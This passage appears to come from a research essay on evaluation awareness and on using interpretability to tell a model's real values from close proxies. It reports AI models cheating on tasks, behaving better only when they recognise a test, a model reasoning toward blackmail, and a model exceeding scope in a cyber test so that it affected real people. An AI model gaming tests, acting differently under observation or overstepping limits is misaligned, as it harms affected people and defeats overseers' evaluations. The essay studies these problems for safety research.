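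Evaluation awareness probably isn't spread evenly across scenarios. Mythos Preview clearly voiced it mainly in scenarios that were extreme or obviously designed as tests, such as one in which the model learns that a misaligned AI has stolen it. A badly aligned model may well do the most harm in these same scenarios. If a model recognises every scenario that would tempt it as a test, but none of the others, the overall rate of awareness could be close to zero and provide almost no evidence of how the model would act on a real temptation.

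### Does recognising a test make a model behave better?

The rival explanation relies on the assumption that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, and the evidence for this is mixed. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in 2025, reasoning about being evaluated reduced a model's covert misconduct. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on evaluation awareness, contrasts this with a 2026 finding from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that Gemini did not reliably behave better when it recognised a scenario as artificial. The team wrote that the effect "depends on what the model thinks the environment is for". Gemini took more unethical actions when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a test of its capabilities, and in one case its reasoning treated blackmail as the solution to the puzzle.

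OpenAI found something similar in its own agents. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable situations in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. In an experiment, telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the test's true objective or a false one changed their success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

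These results are behavioural, but they affect how to interpret internal measurements. If a model's conduct depends mainly on what it thinks is being tested, a direction that represents "this is a test" may be the wrong one to suppress, and researchers would learn little from a null result. They might learn more by looking for separate representations of a test of honesty and a test of skill, and suppressing each in turn.

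An alternative that doesn't require access to activations is to make tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri the system prompts, tool definitions and codebases of real deployments. Their measure of how easily its transcripts pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated to get a higher score did not change significantly. This gives little sign that models had been cheating less because they recognised the test, though even the more realistic transcripts could usually be told apart from real ones.

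The newest models may be different. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice reports a quick and explicitly tentative experiment with a task that offers an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of how agents behave. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Because the line mentions behaviour, it also hints at the test's purpose, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

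On the wider set of tasks that this one came from, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But when an ordinary coding task happened to have exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 exploited them. If that pattern holds up, much of its apparent improvement in honesty came from avoiding traps it could recognise. One task and a few days' work are not enough to establish this, but the experiment is worth repeating with internal readings, which could show whether suppressing recognition of the trap makes the model cheat again.

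A test can also have real consequences. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise in which the model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope and its actions affected real people and organisations. One possible reason is that a model is less careful when it thinks it is playing a game, as Gemini's conduct in scenarios it took for capture-the-flag exercises suggests.

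In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the risk remains low for the 5.2 models.

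## Can internal evidence confirm a value rather than a close proxy?

If the affordability model passed all the intervention tests described earlier, and an auditor looked for other influences and found none, that would be better evidence than anyone has about the values of a commercial model. It still would not confirm that the model had learned the value, because doubts would remain about what any set of successful tests can establish about a network.

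### Many mechanisms can fit the same network

A statistical model is identifiable if data could in principle determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in a similar sense. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. A network could compute "A or B" and "A and B", then check that the first is true and the second is false. It could also compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then check whether either is true.

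The network was small enough for the team to try every possibility. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each as a set of logical steps, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The team also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

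The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. This might be good news for interpreting language models, because they learn many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They acknowledge that results from such small networks may not carry over to language models.

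Much of this variety would not matter for a question about values. If two accounts of the affordability model predict the same choices in every case it could face, they attribute the same value to it by the definition used here, even if they identify different neurons as responsible. But researchers can test only some of those cases, and accounts that match on these may differ on the rest.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about interchange interventions. These require an alignment map, φ, which rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates so that one group of coordinates holds, for example, the price. Researchers copy that group from the source run into the base run, then convert the result back into activations:

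$$h'_b = \varphi^{-1}\left(\varphi(h_s)_{\text{price}},\ \varphi(h_b)_{\text{rest}}\right)$$

Distributed alignment search normally restricts φ to something like a rotation. If φ can be any invertible function, a perfect alignment exists between a network and any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

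Roughly, the result holds because each input produces its own activations, so a complicated enough map can recover the input, calculate what the algorithm would do after the swap, and produce activations that make the network give that answer. Researchers then attribute to the network a computation that the map performs. In the cheese transcripts, "recommend the cheaper one" and "recommend the American one" always agree, so an unrestricted map could align either rule with either model on those data.

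This can happen in practice as well as in theory. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on the task of naming who receives a gift, which researchers had also used to study GPT-2. With flexible maps, interchange accuracy reached 100% even on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

Linear maps came close to a perfect score only late in training, roughly as the model learned the task. A flexible map failed when the sentences used to test it contained different names from those used to fit it. These results suggest that researchers can address the problem by allowing only simple maps and testing them on inputs unlike those used to fit them.

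In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend this remedy. They compare the theorem to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs any computer program. They accept that a network implements every suitable algorithm in a minimal sense, but argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. They cite work by Huang and others on models that judge whether a price falls within a range, in which locating the relevant variables with linear maps helped predict how the models would handle variants of the task, such as prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. A price direction found in the cheese models should pass the same kind of test.

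Restricting the maps to linear ones works better than anyone can currently justify. Sutter and colleagues lean towards this restriction but admit that they cannot give a formal reason for it. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even a simple map may add something the model lacks. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable in a large pretrained language model that requires a non-linear map, though researchers have found such variables in small recurrent networks. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that perfect agreement under interventions does not establish where in the network each variable is.

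### The disjunction problem

Even a simple map that works on new inputs doesn't show what a direction represents. Philosophers call a version of this question the disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor made well known in the 1980s. Horses cause a certain state in a person's mind, but so do cows seen on a dark night. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "horse, or cow on a dark night", and a person who took a cow for a horse made no mistake. A theory of representation has to explain why the state means only "horse".

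A direction in the cheese model could likewise stand for "cheap", "American" or "cheap or American". If every cheap product in the data is American and every expensive one is foreign, all three interpretations fit equally well.

Some philosophers answer that a state represents what it has the function of detecting. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is what helped animals with hearts survive. In a neural network, training takes the place of natural selection. But this answer doesn't help if price and origin always went together in training, because training then favoured responding to either one equally. Philosophers discuss the same difficulty in frogs, which snap at any small, dark, moving thing. Selection equally favoured catching flies and catching small, dark, moving things, because most such things in a pond were flies.

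Researchers can narrow the possible interpretations of the direction by checking how the rest of the network uses it. If the direction also contributes to the model's answers about discounts and household budgets, "price" explains its role much better than "American origin" does.

Fodor's own answer depends on counterfactual cases. Cows cause the "horse" state only because horses do, so if horses stopped causing it, cows would stop too, but horses would still cause it if cows stopped. Researchers can use prompts to look for a similar asymmetry. Suppose a direction responds to the word "American" in a product description. If the direction represents price and the model merely infers a low price from the word, stating a high price should cancel the response, but if it represents origin, the response should remain whatever price is stated.

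Mistakes raise the same problem. Suppose a simple procedure predicts a network's output on every input except one, where the network gets the answer wrong. Geiger and colleagues note that someone could always write a second procedure that fits perfectly by including the error as a special rule. If the better fit were always the better explanation, no network would ever misrepresent anything. They suggest that the simpler procedure may still be the better explanation because it predicts new cases more successfully. For example, a model might recommend only cheap goods, except for one expensive cheese. A good test is to tell it the cheese's price. If it changes its recommendation, it was probably wrong about the price. Otherwise, the exception may be part of its preference.

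All of these tests require cases where the value and the proxy differ, and someone who can tell them apart. Price and origin are easy to separate. Honesty is much harder to separate from "what a careful, well-informed reader would accept as honest", because the person who writes and marks the test cases is at best such a reader.

### Human labels and the model's concepts

A model may also divide up the world differently from the people who study it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions an image classifier that identified a species of fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding it. If a feature that responded to those fingers was active on nearly every photograph of the fish, researchers would probably have named it after the fish. The paper recommends treating descriptions of a network's components as hypotheses.

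Several of the reward-model features discussed earlier had labels that were wrong. A subtler error is a label that is right about the clearest examples but wrong about borderline cases. If the texts that activate a feature most strongly are all outright lies, it will probably be labeled "dishonesty", even though it might be inactive on a true but misleading sales pitch or active on ordinary fiction.

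Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives examples of how such edges form. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters. Another neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An automatic tool concluded that this neuron also had unrelated functions, because it looked only at the preceding text and missed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". A neuron for affordability could similarly respond to things that are second-hand, plain or badly made, and a model that relied on it would sometimes choose badly made things over cheap ones.

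Researchers can test a feature's label by using it to make predictions. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, describes a demanding version of this test in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers predict from the label alone how active the feature should be on each text, replace its real activity with the prediction, and check whether the model still performs as well. If the "dishonesty" feature is inactive on misleading sales pitches, the prediction will be wrong there, and using it may change the model's output.

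The match also doesn't need to be perfect. Honest people disagree about white lies, so a model could have its own view of them and still value honesty. A mismatch would be more serious if the model did not treat it as dishonest to give its developers a literally true report that hid a failure. Tests of a feature's label should focus on cases like this one, which may be very different from the examples used to choose the label.

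### What the decomposition leaves out

When researchers look for a proxy and find none, it may be in a part of the computation that their methods don't capture. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 survey led by Fazl Barez, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour under study. For methods that rebuild a model's activations, such as sparse autoencoders, one measure of completeness is

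$$\text{loss recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}$$

Here *L* is the model's prediction loss with original, reconstructed or ablated activations. If these losses are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, loss recovery is (10.0 − 2.4)/(10.0 − 2.0), or 95%.

A loss recovery of 95% is an average over all inputs, so it can hide a proxy that affects only a few of them. Suppose a proxy affects 1 answer in 200, and leaving it out of the reconstruction raises the loss on those answers by 4. The average loss rises by only 0.02, which lowers loss recovery by a quarter of a percentage point. The missing 5% could include 20 such proxies. A proxy that influences choices only when it conflicts with the intended value, which may be rare, would barely change the figure.

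An unsuccessful search for a proxy is some evidence that the model doesn't have one, and how strong that evidence is depends on how often the same search finds proxies that are known to be there. Benchmarks like AuditBench measure this by planting behaviours in models. Suppose a method finds planted proxies 40% of the time and never reports one that isn't there. If the chance that a model has a proxy is 50% before the search, a search that finds nothing lowers it to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.50), or 37.5%. With a method that finds 90% of planted proxies, it would fall to about 9%. These figures would be too optimistic if naturally occurring proxies were harder to find than planted ones, as they may well be.

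### How much does passing a test prove?

The same arithmetic applies to tests that a model passes. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the model has the value instead of a close proxy:

$$\frac{P(\text{value} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{proxy} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{value})}{P(\text{proxy})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{value})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{proxy})}$$

Suppose that 90% of models with the value pass a test and 60% of models with a close proxy also pass. A pass multiplies the odds that a model has the value by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability rises from 50% to 60%. A failure is more informative because it multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, which lowers the probability from 50% to 20%.

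More tests help a lot if their results are independent, meaning that once we know whether a model has the value or a proxy, its result on one test doesn't help us predict its result on another. Each of five passes would then multiply the odds by 1.5, raising them to about 7.6 to 1, or a probability of 88%.

Real tests are rarely independent, because a proxy that passes one test will often pass others like it. Suppose that 60% of the proxy models prefer familiar things, and that familiar things are usually cheap in these tests. These models pass each test 90% of the time, exactly as often as models with the value. The other 40% have a cruder proxy and pass only 15% of the time. On any single test, the pass rate for proxy models is still 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 60%. The table shows what happens as passes accumulate.

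| Tests passed in a row | Probability of the value, independent tests | Probability of the value, tests that share a weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 62.1% |
| 5 | 88% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 98% | 62.5% |

The tests in the last column quickly rule out the crude proxy. Further passes are then useless, because models that prefer familiar things pass as often as models that value affordability. A test that separates familiarity from affordability is much more informative. Suppose researchers ask about cheap goods that few people have heard of, and 90% of the models that value affordability pass but only 20% of those that prefer familiar things do. One pass on this test after five on the others raises the probability that the model values affordability from 62.5% to 88%.

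The best argument for combining internal and behavioural evidence is that the two are likely to go wrong for different reasons. Passing both a questionnaire about shopping and a test that swaps price activations is therefore stronger evidence than passing two questionnaires. But internal tests can share a weakness too. If the direction thought to represent price actually tracks familiarity, five interventions that all use it are close to a single test.

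The rates in this example are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for a commercial model. Researchers could estimate them by training some models to have a value and others to have a close proxy, as Baines and colleagues did with their dispatchers, and running the same tests on both groups. The starting odds also matter. If only one model in ten had the value, a single pass would raise the probability that a model has it from 10% to about 14%.

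Failures are more informative than passes, so it is easier to reject a bad model than to certify a good one. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes an early proposal that relied on this. Olah, a pioneer of the field, hoped developers would inspect a trained model and, if they found that it had learned "some sort of potentially dangerous proxy", discard it and train another. The plan assumes that the model isn't trying to deceive the tools. The arithmetic above also applies. If each new model has an even chance of having the value, and developers keep training until one passes the 90%-and-60% test, the model they end up with has a 60% chance of having the value.

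### What a well-supported claim would need

*Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes judging interpretability claims on five dimensions. The table applies them to the claim that a model chooses by price.

| Dimension | What it measures | What the affordability claim would need |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether importance scores match the effects of interventions | The parts with the highest scores affect the choice most when researchers change them |
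| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified parts explain | The price mechanism affects most recommendations, and researchers report the exceptions |
| Stability | Whether findings survive changes that should not matter | Other random seeds, settings and wordings give the same result |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific | Removing the mechanism weakens the preference, and the mechanism alone largely preserves it |
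| Human interpretability | Whether people can use the explanation | People who see it predict new choices better than people who don't |

The survey gives formulas for most of these, and those for causal validity are the most relevant to values. Let *M* be a model's average preference for the cheaper product, measured in log-odds, and let *S* be the price mechanism. Then

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{without } S)}{M(\text{original})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{only } S)}{M(\text{original})}$$

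If the preference is normally 4.0 and falls to 1.0 without the price mechanism, necessity is 0.75. If it is 2.8 when everything outside the mechanism is set to reference values, sufficiency is 0.70. The survey also recommends comparing such figures with those for random parts of the same size.

Specificity is how much removing the mechanism changes the target behaviour, divided by the sum of the changes in the target and in a set of control behaviours. Suppose that removing the price mechanism changes the preference for cheap goods by 3.0, the preference for American goods by 0.6 and the preference for familiar goods by 0.4. Specificity is then 3.0/4.0, or 0.75. If the researchers had instead used grammar and arithmetic as controls, and neither had changed, specificity would have been 1.0, the maximum.

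Whether the framework can distinguish a value from a proxy therefore depends largely on the controls. If familiar goods were always cheap in the tests, a mechanism for choosing familiar goods could be faithful, complete, stable, necessary and sufficient on those tests. To support a claim about a value, researchers should name the most plausible proxies, use them as controls, and include test cases where each one conflicts with the value. They should also report results for the base model, since the survey's general protocol doesn't test whether fine-tuning produced the mechanism.

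According to the survey, its thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, studies with human participants are slow and expensive, and a method may do well on one kind of task and badly on another. Running the whole protocol for each of the 66 values that Liu and colleagues took from Anthropic's constitution would be a very large project.

### How much better could the methods become?

Researchers disagree about whether fully explaining a model's computation is a realistic aim. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has largely given up on it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explains that it now works on problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures progress with "proxy tasks". These are measurable stand-ins for a research goal, unrelated to the proxies that models learn. The team's main example is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers raised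 the measured rate of misalignment from 0% to about 8% by suppressing the model's recognition of tests. They did not need to understand the rest of the model to do this.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders also influenced the decision. The team spent much of 2024 making the autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately and sparsely, but later concluded that this work had revealed little about whether they were useful. It had also predicted that probes built on a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, which turned out to be mostly false. The team does not rule out more ambitious goals, but it thinks more researchers should take the pragmatic approach. One commenter on the post objected that important scientific discoveries tend to come from curiosity rather than plans to have an impact, and another replied that most progress in the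 world is incremental.

Gao argues for continuing to seek full understanding, especially where rival explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model might be scheming. He compares behavioural testing to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger. He acknowledges that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that researchers have devised, but he sees rapid progress on weaker tests. In 2022, explaining how GPT-2 names the recipient of a gift took more than two dozen attention heads. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels.

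Those simpler explanations come from small models that the team trained from scratch to have few connections, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls the approach "a very ambitious bet". A commenter on Gao's post raised the more basic objection that nobody can be certain of the answer to even one question about a model without showing that no hidden structure anywhere in it changes the answer. This is a serious problem for confirming a value, but it doesn't rule out becoming much more confident. Another commenter defended the ambitious programme over the pragmatic one, arguing that if developers use an internal signal to decide which models to keep or how to train them, they favour models in which the signal no longer reveals the problem.

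Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic about how readable models already are. Many researchers believed that networks use the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts, which is the main reason for using sparse autoencoders. Cammarata's preliminary study of Qwen3-32B seems to count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of these poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

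He presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If he is right, researchers could often study a model's own neurons instead of relying on a dictionary that leaves part of the activations unexplained, and could compare a base model with its fine-tuned version neuron by neuron. But 2–4% of the neurons in a model of this size is still tens of thousands, and knowing what each one detects doesn't explain how a preference arises from all of them. DPO made models less toxic through small shifts in neurons throughout the network. If training on affordability works the same way, researchers could label nearly every neuron accurately and still have to work out whether thousands of tiny changes add up to a preference for what is cheap or for what is familiar.
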